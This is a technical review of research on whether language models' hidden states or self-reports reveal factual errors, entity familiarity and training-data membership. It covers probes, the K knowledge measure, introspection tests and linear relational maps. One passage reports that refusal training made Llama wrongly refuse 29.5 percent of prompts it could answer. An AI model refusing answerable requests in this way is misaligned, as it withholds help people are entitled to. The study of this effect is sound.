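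Cheang and colleagues tested two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To classify the errors, they blocked the attention that carries information from the person's name to later tokens, and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and *unassociated* if it wasn't. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

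They then trained probes to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states at the last token of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
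| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The pattern was similar in Mistral, where the best probe scored 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. A probe that detects truth should work on both kinds, but these work well only when the model makes little use of the name, as the authors' account predicts. That account also fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's error when it named a paper for Andrej Karpathy, where it linked a familiar name to a famous title.

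The same difference appeared when the researchers trained Llama to refuse. After it was trained to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep 1,000 correct answers, Llama refused 82 percent of new prompts from the unassociated group but only 28 percent from the associated group. It also wrongly refused 29.5 percent of prompts it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised refusals in that group to only 33 percent. Refusal training therefore seems to generalize mainly to subjects the model hardly recognizes.

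#### Objections to the recall account

Cheang and colleagues chose associated errors because, like correct answers, they depend heavily on the name, so the definition guarantees some similarity inside the model. They acknowledge this for the attention results. They also disturbed the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and found that both positions mattered about as much for associated errors as for correct answers. This evidence is only partly independent, because information from the name normally reaches the last token through the attention they had blocked.

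The probes' scores on associated errors are weak but also above chance. The best was 0.69 (uncertainty range 0.66 to 0.72), whereas page views were useless, so something in the hidden states separates some of these errors from correct answers. It may be information about truth, but the comparison did not include a text-only classifier. If Llama gets birth dates wrong more often than spouses, for example, a probe could score above chance by detecting the type of question.

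Associated errors may be less common than the argument suggests. Among the most popular third or so of subjects, Llama answered correctly 52 percent of the time, made associated errors 14 percent and unassociated errors 34 percent. Even for these people, fewer than a third of its errors were associated. The proportions depend on the chosen threshold and on the use of questions about relatives and birth dates, which are often hard to answer even about famous people.

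The result is more encouraging for identifying what was in a model's training data than for detecting its mistakes, because a signal that stays strong when the model gives a wrong answer about a familiar person is close to a familiarity signal. But page views alone separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. Anyone using the probe as evidence of exposure would have to show what it adds beyond the person's fame. For a whole article, the equivalent check is whether a classifier can do as well as the probe using only the text.

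### Evidence that probes detect errors

Earlier work made stronger claims. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) compared a model's hidden states after it read a correct and a false answer to the same question, and found rich information about truthfulness in how the states changed. Because the question was the same both times, its wording can't explain the difference. But the researchers supplied the answers, so the result doesn't show that the model's state before answering predicts whether its own answer will be right.

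Such a comparison can have its own misleading cues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. It tested a probe on pairs of partly written answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 pairs. In a second set of 237 pairs, it did so 76 percent of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier, but only 52 percent of the time otherwise. The probe may have been detecting which answer was closer to finishing.

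Kazei's results for Llama 3.2 3B are better evidence for an error signal. He used two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. PopQA consists of questions generated from database facts, and TriviaQA is a collection of trivia questions. He balanced the samples so that half the answers were correct.

| Model | PopQA margin in points | TriviaQA margin in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 | +21.3 |
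| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | +9.6 |

Llama often refuses to answer, so its probe might have been predicting refusals instead of errors. When Kazei removed the refusals, the margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Size probably doesn't explain the gap between models, because the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA.

Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden states contain much richer information about correctness than Qwen's, but his PopQA figures suggest a smaller difference. With refusals excluded, the probe was 82.4 percent accurate for Llama and 79.2 percent for Qwen, while the best text-only classifier reached 61.6 percent for Llama and 75.9 percent for Qwen. The probe's lead over the text-only classifier is larger for Llama mostly because Qwen's errors are easier to predict from the question, which leaves less for the hidden states to add. On TriviaQA, the difference in probe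 accuracy between the two models accounts for more of the gap.

The models differed more when Kazei trained a probe on one of the three question sets and tested it unchanged on another. He measured each probe's advantage over always predicting the more common outcome.

| Model | Average advantage on the same set | Average advantage on a different set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +18.9 points | +15.2 points |
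| Gemma 2 2B | +13.1 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +8.7 points | −1.2 points |

Llama's probe kept about 81 percent of its advantage, so it can't be relying mainly on cues specific to one question set. But this test counted refusals as not correct. Llama declined 63 percent of the PopQA questions and nearly all the recent ones in ConfabQA, so a signal for refusal could account for some of the transfer.

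Kazei suggests that Meta's chat training produced Llama's signal, because it included examples of refusing questions that an earlier version of the model had answered confidently and incorrectly. The developers of Qwen3 and Gemma report no similar step. The explanation is plausible, but the three model families differ in many other ways, and Kazei didn't train versions of one model with and without the step.

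A signal that transfers between data sets could still be a signal of recall. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, and a classifier that counts words learns almost nothing from a name it sees once, while Llama's hidden states may reveal which names are familiar. Familiar names tend to get correct answers. Kazei didn't compare the probe with page views, which worked nearly as well as probes did on the unassociated errors in Cheang and colleagues' test. The probes for invented names in long answers, described earlier, are ambiguous in the same way because their labels don't separate errors about familiar subjects from other errors.

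In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted errors by how the model answers when asked again. They asked each question in up to 30 wordings and under several settings. They treated the knowledge as present but unreliably used if any version produced the correct answer, and as absent or inaccessible if every version produced a confident error. Among 14 detection methods, those that use internal signals were more informative about the persistent errors than those that use only the output, but these errors remained hard to detect.

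This may be compatible with the high scores for unassociated errors, because the two groups aren't the same. An associated error, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, could also persist when the question is reworded. Kim and colleagues also put errors in a separate category if the model expressed doubt in any version, which probably removes some of the easiest cases. A more direct test of the dispute over Llama 3.2 3B would measure its probe on associated errors alone, with page views and the question's wording as baselines. If the probe still did much better than the baselines, familiarity with the subject would no longer be enough to explain its lead.

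## Asking the model directly: stated recognition compared with internal signals

Asking a model what was in its training data would be easier than using probes, which require labelled examples and access to the model's hidden states, if the model's answers were reliable. One way to check the answers is to compare the model's outputs with its hidden states on the same items, and the most detailed comparison of this kind concerns facts.

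### Ranking answers from inside and outside the model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. They asked the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 questions whose answers (spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels) are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer from their database if it was missing, and had another model grade the sampled answers.

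They then paired every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of these pairs that a given score ranks the right way round:

K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

This measure is much like an AUROC calculated separately for each question. Its value depends on which score is used. *External* scores use only the probabilities a model gives to words. One is the probability that the model generates the answer. Another, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer.

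Gekhman and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B in which the question is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
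| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and K is the fraction in which the correct answer scores higher. Under generation probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo" higher than two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, but it gives both correct answers less than 0.5, so a yes-or-no test with a cutoff of 0.5 would reject them.

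The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, the gap was 40 percent of the best external score, as it would be if the scores were 0.70 and 0.50. It was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so having the models check an answer revealed more than having them produce one.

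In about 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2 percent when counting only questions where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1 percent.

Part of the gap may come from training. The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no such training. The correct answers in its training set also matched the database's wording exactly, and the wrong ones came from sampling with very high randomness, so the probe may have partly learned what a database answer looks like. This would matter most when the model never generated the correct answer, because the researchers then added it in the database's wording. Training a classifier on only the text of the answers, as Kazei did with questions, would show how much this contributes.

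Gekhman and colleagues tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, but dropped this because it worked poorly. The 40 percent gap therefore also isn't quite between a model's hidden states and what it would state in words, and that gap is probably larger.

K measures knowledge of facts, not recognition of texts. A model can learn who wrote a novel from other texts without training on the novel. The method carries over to membership judgments if pairs of member and non-member texts replace the correct and incorrect answers. The result makes it more plausible that a model could hold usable information about its training data that its answers don't reveal, but it doesn't show that any model does.

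### Asking a model whether it can answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), an early example of asking a model to judge answers, introduced P(True), the probability that the model gives to the reply "True". This probability preserves useful detail that the one-word reply loses. A model that gives "True" a probability of 0.6 for one answer and 0.95 for another will normally write "True" both times.

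Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, scored what models said about their own knowledge rather than their internal signals. They gave 18 models hard questions from two collections, GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which their developers have since replaced. After each answer, the researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether it thought it knew how to solve the problem. The score is the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly and said yes, or answered incorrectly and said no.

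This score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right. If it always says no, it scores 80 percent without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A second model also gets 20 right, and says yes for 15 of those and for 25 of the 80 it got wrong. It says yes more often when its answer is right, but it scores only 70 percent. Comparing how often a model says yes after right answers and after wrong ones would avoid this problem.

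People did much better than most models on self-awareness, the category that includes the knowledge-boundary test. The weakest of three human groups beat the median model by 50.6 percent. But this overall lead doesn't show how large the human advantage was on the knowledge-boundary test, because it also includes a test of recognizing one's own writing, for which Li and colleagues fixed the human score at 100 percent after a pilot. They left out the category's other two tests, which don't suit people, so only the knowledge-boundary scores could vary between the human groups.

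AwarenessBench compares a model's statements with its results and doesn't examine its hidden states. A model could do well on it by learning which kinds of questions are usually hard, and another model could learn this just as easily.

### Can a model describe itself better than an outsider could?

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a statement draws on the model's internal state. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped cause it. To test for this link, researchers look for *privileged access*, information about oneself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognize without watching their own behavior. For a language model, the usual test is whether it describes itself more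 accurately than another model can from the same text.

#### Positive results

Some of the strongest evidence that models can use internal information about themselves comes from training them to predict their own behavior. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior. Since the second model had learned from those records, the first probably used internal information that the second lacked.

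Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model may have been simulating what it would do, a possibility that Binder and colleagues acknowledge. A model could judge its familiarity with a name in the same way, by predicting whether it would answer a question about that person. But the judgment would then repeat the errors in the model's behavior, so a model that invents biographies for everyone would judge every name familiar.

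A study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues also describe, more directly addresses what training leaves behind. The researchers trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from the question. Training had therefore left information in the models that they could put into words, although they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their own processing. There is also some evidence that a model has an advantage in reading its own activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that training a model to interpret activations usually works better when it starts from the model that produced them than from a different one.

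#### Negative results

Models did worse in a test that is more like asking about recognition. Song and colleagues compared models' statements about whether a sentence is grammatical with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The probability a model assigns to a text is often used to judge whether the text was in its training data, so this result is a reason to doubt that a model's statements about a text draw on that probability.

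*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can report their *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly they choose each word. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Other models made the same judgment from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than an outside model. It usually reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the setting was.

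This is weaker evidence against introspection than it looks. The software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its scores for the next word, so the temperature affects the hidden states only through the words the model chooses. Another model can read those words too. A familiarity signal, by contrast, is in the hidden states before the model writes anything.

#### Tests that the input alone can solve

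Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that seemed to show models monitoring their own hidden states. In one, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, some ethical and some not, with labels calculated from its own hidden states. Llama then predicted the labels of new descriptions better than chance. But the labels largely followed whether the action was ethical, which Llama could infer from the text.

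To remove this cue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical judgments before training the probe that produced the labels. The labels still came from Llama's hidden states but no longer followed the meaning of the text, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. The original result therefore no longer counts as evidence of privileged access. Llama may still have access to other directions in its hidden states, since training on shuffled judgments produces an arbitrary direction that the model may not use.

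Another experiment measured how strongly a model relies on a fact it has learned when the prompt contradicts it, for instance by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The model then had to predict which of three levels its reliance would fall into. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make the same prediction from only the vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. On one version of the task, the classifier was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Singh and colleagues suspect these vectors reflect how common the names are. If so, a model could correctly claim to know a person's name because the name looks common, without using any memory of the person.

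When researchers inject a concept directly into a model's hidden states, the model can't identify it by reading the text. Lindsey (2025) found that Claude models could sometimes report such an injection and rarely reported one when there was none. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the original pattern, but also reported many of these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "altered prompt" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no interference. The models may only have noticed that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

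They also set a higher standard for introspection than a membership judgment needs. They require a model to represent its own internal states, so a simple rule that prints a warning when a number passes a threshold wouldn't count. Such a rule would be enough for a membership judgment if the number reflected exposure. The confusion between kinds of unusual input is a more serious problem for membership judgments. A model that can't tell an injected concept from a strange prompt might also call a text unfamiliar because it is badly written, and call a new but conventional article familiar.

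### "Was this text in your training data?"

The most direct test would be to ask this question of a model whose training text is public, such as Pythia or OLMo, and check each answer against that text. A limited search found no study reporting the results of such a test.

In *MIA-Tuner*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closest to comparing a model's stated recognition with its internal signals. They asked chat versions of six models, including Pythia 6.9B, whether a passage was in their training data, and scored each passage by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Before asking, they trained a *soft prompt* for each model, a set of adjustable vectors placed before the question, on passages labelled as in or not in the training data. With this training, Pythia's answers reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.738 for the best of seven methods that calculate a score from the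 model's word probabilities.

The labels make this result hard to interpret. The members were Wikipedia event articles created before 2017, and the non-members were articles about events after March 1, 2024. Training could have taught the soft prompt to make the model answer "No" to passages about recent events. Fu and colleagues found that 60 labelled passages were enough to exceed 0.95 with Llama 2, as one would expect if the groups differ in an easily learned way. They didn't check the labels against Pythia's public training text. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be trained to distinguish old articles from new ones in its yes-or-no answers, but not that it recognizes what it has read.

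Fu and colleagues also found that most existing methods worked less well on chat models than on the corresponding base models. For example, the average AUROC of a method based on how well the model predicts the passage fell from 0.641 to 0.612. They suggest that chat training causes models to forget some of their earlier training data. If they are right, asking a model directly has an additional disadvantage, because it requires a chat model, which has a weaker trace of the text than its base model.

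An early evaluation, *ChatGPT* (2023), recorded ChatGPT's answers about which public data sets it had been trained on. The answers overlapped with the researchers' estimates of which sets were probably in its training data, but neither was checked against the data itself. ChatGPT could have produced matching answers based on how old and well known each data set was.

Psychologists use a similar procedure with people, who study a list and then judge whether each test item is old or new. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) gave this task to models, but the list was in the prompt, so it was still available to the models when they answered. The paper's scoring method would still be useful for testing recognition of training text. It records the models' answers and also the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "old" and "new", which can differ between two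 items even when the model gives the same answer to both.

### Three reasons the answer may not match the signal

When a probe separates familiar from unfamiliar items but the model's answers don't, there are three main possible explanations. The table shows the results each would produce in an experiment that tests the probe and the model's answers on the same texts. The *yes-no score* is the model's logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No". The probe results apply only if the researchers have ruled out cues such as date and style.

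| Explanation | AUROC of the yes-no score | AUROC of the probe | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The signal doesn't reach the answer | about 0.5 | above 0.5 | read the hidden states, or train the model to report them |
| The signal reaches the answer weakly, against a bias | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | change the cutoff between yes and no |
| The signal lacks the information | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | use other evidence |

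A bias toward answering yes can completely hide the information in a model's scores. Suppose a model's yes-no scores are 2.8 and 2.1 for two texts it trained on, and 2.3 and 1.0 for two it didn't. It says yes to all four, so its answers don't distinguish the two groups. But if we pair each text it trained on with each one it didn't, the trained-on text scores higher in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

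Gemma 2 2B's bias toward "Yes" for unknown names fits this explanation best. Steering the familiarity latents shifted that bias only slightly. The larger Gemma 2 9B showed a similar bias in the Volvo example, where it gave "True" a probability, P(True), above 0.9 for four answers, two of which were wrong. P(True) still ranked the answers better than their generation probabilities did.

It is harder to show that a signal never affects the answer. In the three models that never refused Brzezinka's questions, the signal might have had no effect, or it might have raised the probability of a refusal by too little to change any reply. Counting refusals can't distinguish between these cases, but measuring the probability of a refusal could.

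The third explanation is likely for ordinary sentences. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exactly how often sentences from six novels appear in the training texts of OLMo-2 and Pythia, and measured each model's *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. The loss of OLMo-2 1B had an AUROC of only 0.60 when the members were sentences from the middle of the novels and the non-members were mostly versions with one word changed. The AUROC was no higher for sentences that appear 100 to 999 times in the training texts than for those that appear fewer than 10 times. It was 0.83 for 12 famous lines, which appear a median of about 1,200 times, but with so few lines the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.98.

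Some sentences are easier to predict than others, so comparing different sentences can mislead. Nik Khah therefore gave the same 747 sentences to models from both families and tested whether the family that had seen a sentence more times predicted it better. Within each novel, the rank correlation for the 7B models was −0.08, which was in the expected direction but accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation. For the 13B models it was −0.07 and could have been due to chance.

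This test used loss, so it can't show whether the hidden states contain more information than the model's predictions do. The result is consistent with the strong signals for names, because a famous person's name appears in many different texts, while a sentence from the middle of a novel appears mostly in copies of that novel. But if a few dozen copies of a sentence leave almost no trace in the model, asking the model about that sentence won't produce a reliable answer, however the question is worded.

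Researchers could also use Nik Khah's counts to run the missing test of direct questions. They could ask a chat model built on OLMo-2 whether it had seen each sentence, then compare its yes-no scores with those of a probe on the same hidden states. The edited sentences would make poor non-members, because the models preferred the original wording by about the same amount whether it appeared once or a hundred times. It would be better to compare sentences from the same novel that have different numbers of copies.

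## Pythia, OLMo and GPT-J: internal signals checked against the training corpus

A few open models were trained on text that anyone can search, so researchers can count how often a name occurred in training instead of estimating it from fame. Pythia and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 2021) were trained on the Pile, and OLMo was trained on a larger collection called Dolma. Srinivas and colleagues used counts from the Pile to check the labels for a probe on Pythia. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) also did the reverse and estimated the counts from the model.

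### What a count of a name measures

Search tools count strings of characters, so a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team only "the Bills", and a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in English Wikipedia. It built an index that links each mention to the right person or thing, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and compared it with plain string search. As the searches returned more passages, the share that were about the target fell to 84 percent for an exact search on the main name and to 27 percent for a search that ignored capital letters and included nicknames. Adding nicknames to find missed mentions mostly brought in wrong ones. The index stayed above 97 percent.

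These errors hardly matter when comparing a name that occurs a thousand times with one that never occurs, but they matter more when researchers try to rank names by frequency or decide whether an obscure person appeared in the corpus at all.

Even an accurate count of how often a fact appears in the training text doesn't show whether a model retained it. Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models on the indexed text and tested a one-billion-parameter model at intervals during training. Between one test and the next, the model learned about 8 percent of the facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot about 5 percent of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

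### Real and invented names in the Pile

Srinivas and colleagues started with Wikipedia facts about where people were born or died, where companies are headquartered, who owns products and what positions athletes play. For each real subject, they had Google's Gemma 4 31B invent replacements with a similar background, so those for Allan Peiper, an Australian cyclist, had to sound Australian.

The counts given earlier, with medians of 112 to 1,989 for real names and 0 to 2 for invented ones, come from a sample. Each real name had several replacements, so looking up every name would have taken too long. The probe's labels therefore record whether a name was real or invented, and the counts only show that this usually matches whether the name appeared in Pythia's training corpus.

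The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the name, in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It reached AUROCs above 0.90 in the models with more than 2 billion parameters, and lower scores in the smaller ones. It performed best at layers just before the middle of each model.

The probe did worst on birthplaces and places of death. This type of fact also had the most invented names that turned up in the Pile, and Srinivas and colleagues suggest that these wrongly labelled names confused the probe. We would expect this if the probe detects exposure. But an invented person's name usually combines an ordinary first name and surname, so it is more likely both to occur by chance and to look real. A probe that relied on spelling would also have the most trouble with such names.

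#### Which controls the study has

Giving the invented names a similar background removes the most obvious cue, such as a Polish surname for an Australian cyclist. Cross-validation shows that the probe hasn't just memorized its training names. The probe reads the hidden state at the name's last token. In the shortest prompts, such as "Allan Peiper was born in", the name comes first, so that state can't contain anything about the rest of the question.

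The name's spelling is then the main alternative explanation, and the study reports no classifier that uses only spelling. In Brzezinka's Polish names, letters alone gave an AUROC of 0.786. In this study, a single language model invented all the replacements, so a probe could also learn patterns in that model's output, such as overused surnames. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal this, because the same patterns appear in every part of the data.

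Larger models memorize more names, but they also learn more about which names are plausible, so either could explain the improvement with model size. The 70-million-parameter model has little room to store facts about minor cyclists and companies, so its success may come largely from how the names are spelled.

Srinivas and colleagues also did not compare the real names with one another. They had counts for hundreds of them and could have checked whether the probe's score rises with the count. They could also have tested real names from after the training cutoff, as Brzezinka suggests.

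The labels are least reliable for the rarest names, which matter most when judging whether a name appeared in the training data. Where the median count for invented names is 2, about half of them occurred in the Pile at least twice, yet the probe learned to classify them as unseen. Even a perfect score would show only that the probe separates names with many occurrences from names with very few. Such a probe would probably classify a person mentioned in a single article as unseen.

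#### Specific answers about people who don't exist

A model that doesn't know where a cyclist was born could still truthfully say "a region in his country". Srinivas and colleagues call this a *Gricean retreat*, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker is as informative as needed but asserts only what he has grounds for. They collected completions from the 1.4B and 12B models and had another model grade them for truth and specificity. Its labels matched those of human annotators 94.1 percent of the time for truth and 87.4 percent for specificity.

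Both models overwhelmingly gave specific answers, whether the name was real or invented. A second probe, on the hidden state just before the answer, could predict whether the answer would be specific. The hidden states carried information about both the name and the coming answer, but unfamiliar names didn't make the answers more general.

A model might give a specific ending only because its first word forced it to continue that way. To rule this out, the researchers wrote several correct general endings for each sentence and compared their probability under the model with that of a wrong specific ending. The smaller models assigned higher probability to the general endings, while the larger ones assigned higher probability to the specific ones, even for invented names. Adding more background about the person strengthened this tendency. The models in which the probe worked best were therefore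 also the most likely to make up a place.

This is weaker evidence of a failure than it sounds, because the Pythia models are base models, which are trained to guess. Some of the general endings are also unnatural. The list for Peiper includes "his birthplace", but almost nobody writes that a man was born in his birthplace, so a model can give that ending a low probability without being overconfident about Peiper. The result is consistent with the Bielik models, which separated real from invented names but described both. The Pythia result doesn't show how a chat model trained to admit ignorance would use the same signal.

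### Linear maps from a subject to a fact

Merullo and colleagues, who didn't use invented names, measured how simply a model computes a fact and compared that with how often the two halves of the fact occurred together in the training data.

Their measure is based on a *linear relational embedding* (LRE), a linear map that imitates how a model gets from a subject to an answer. Take the sentence "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and o the final hidden state at the last token, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The true function F that turns s into o passes through many layers and is not linear. The LRE replaces it with

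o ≈ βWs + b

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a constant vector and β is a number that corrects the scale. The same W, b and β must work for every subject in a relation, so the map that takes Miles Davis to "trumpet" must also take Cat Stevens to "guitar".

The researchers calculate W from eight example subjects. For each subject sᵢ they find the *Jacobian* Jᵢ, a grid that records how much each number in o changes when they nudge each number in s. Then

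W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

Suppose each hidden state were a single number and there were only two examples. In the first, s = 1, o = 4 and the slope is 2. In the second, s = 3, o = 9 and the slope is 4. W is the average slope, 3. The constants, o minus the slope times s, are 4 − 2 = 2 and 9 − 12 = −3, and b is their average, −0.5. With β = 1, the map predicts o = 3 × 2 − 0.5 = 5.5 for a new subject with s = 2.

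There are two ways to score a map. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the map predicts the same word as the model. To measure *causality*, researchers use the map in reverse to work out a change to the subject's hidden state that should make the model give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Causality is how often these changes work. Merullo and colleagues mostly use causality, because a map can score high on faithfulness when the model predicts the same word for almost every subject.

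### How often a pair has to occur

Merullo's team studied 24 types of fact in two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and in GPT-J. For OLMo, they searched about 2 trillion tokens, grouped into the sequences the models had read during training, and counted how often a subject and its answer appeared in the same sequence. This gave them counts for eight stages of training and for the end. For GPT-J, they counted pairs within whole documents in the Pile.

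In OLMo 7B, the causality of the map for a type of fact had a correlation of 0.82 with how often, on average, the subject and answer (such as "France" and "Paris") appeared together in the training data. The correlations were lower for counts of the subject alone (0.66) and of the answer alone (0.59).

Above a certain average count, causality was nearly always high, with an average of more than 0.9.

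| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The stage of training made little difference. Very common pairs already had good maps after 41 billion tokens, about 2 percent of training. The smaller OLMo model needed about four times as many co-occurrences as the larger one, but with only three models, the effect of size is a guess.

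Each threshold is an average over all the pairs in a type of fact, so it can't serve as a cutoff for a single name. Some types below the threshold also had good maps. A model can learn facts even when the map for them is poor. Given five examples, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time, although star and constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average and the map's causality was 44 percent.

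Merullo and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes good maps, because testing that would have required retraining the models on altered text. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker relationship in the newer OLMo 3 7B. It compared document counts from the model's training data with faithfulness across 28 types of fact. The rank correlation was 0.46 for co-occurrences of the subject and answer, 0.57 for the answer alone and 0.14 for the subject alone.

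The two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable, because the second study used a different model, a different way of counting, and faithfulness, the measure that Merullo's team had avoided. Faithfulness can be high simply because there are few possible answers, as with the map from landmarks to continents, which was 92 percent faithful. The second study also found a better predictor than any of the counts, with a correlation of 0.74, in how strongly the subject's hidden state suggested the answer when the prompt said only that the subject "is known for" something. A pair's frequency is probably one of several things that shape the map.

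The maps may also be less specific to one type of fact than they look. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the map for each type of fact to the subjects of every other type. Many maps worked on facts they weren't built for, because they picked out a general property. For example, the map for the country of a capital city and the map for the country of a food both extract a country. Christ and colleagues trained their maps on correct answers instead of averaging slopes, so the finding may not fully apply to maps made by averaging. If it does, a good map for one type of fact may partly reflect how often similar facts appeared in the training data.

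### Estimating counts from the model

If common pairs lead to good maps, a map's quality should help predict how common the pairs are in the training text. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a *random forest*, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. It predicted either how often an answer such as "The Beatles" occurred, or how often the answer and a subject such as "John Lennon" occurred together. They tested it only on types of fact it hadn't been trained on.

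One version of the forest used only the model's outputs: the probability of the correct answer and how often the model got it right. The other also used the scores of the linear maps. A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count, so an estimate of 1,000 was correct if the true count was between 100 and 10,000.

The version with the maps predicted the answer's frequency correctly about 70 percent of the time. Its average error was 2.1 in natural logarithms, a factor of about 8. The version that used only outputs had an average error of 4.2, a factor of about 67, and was barely better than guessing. The maps helped much less with co-occurrences, where the average error was 1.9 with them and 2.3 without, or factors of about 7 and 10. The researchers don't regard that as a real improvement over always predicting the average.

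A method like this would be most useful for a model whose weights are public but whose training text is secret. To simulate that case, the researchers trained the forest on one model and tested it on the other, adjusting for the size of each model's training corpus. The table shows the share of predictions within a factor of ten.

| What the forest predicts | Trained on → tested on | With linear maps | Outputs only | Always the average |
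| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer's count | OLMo → GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Answer's count | GPT-J → OLMo | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Pair's count | OLMo → GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
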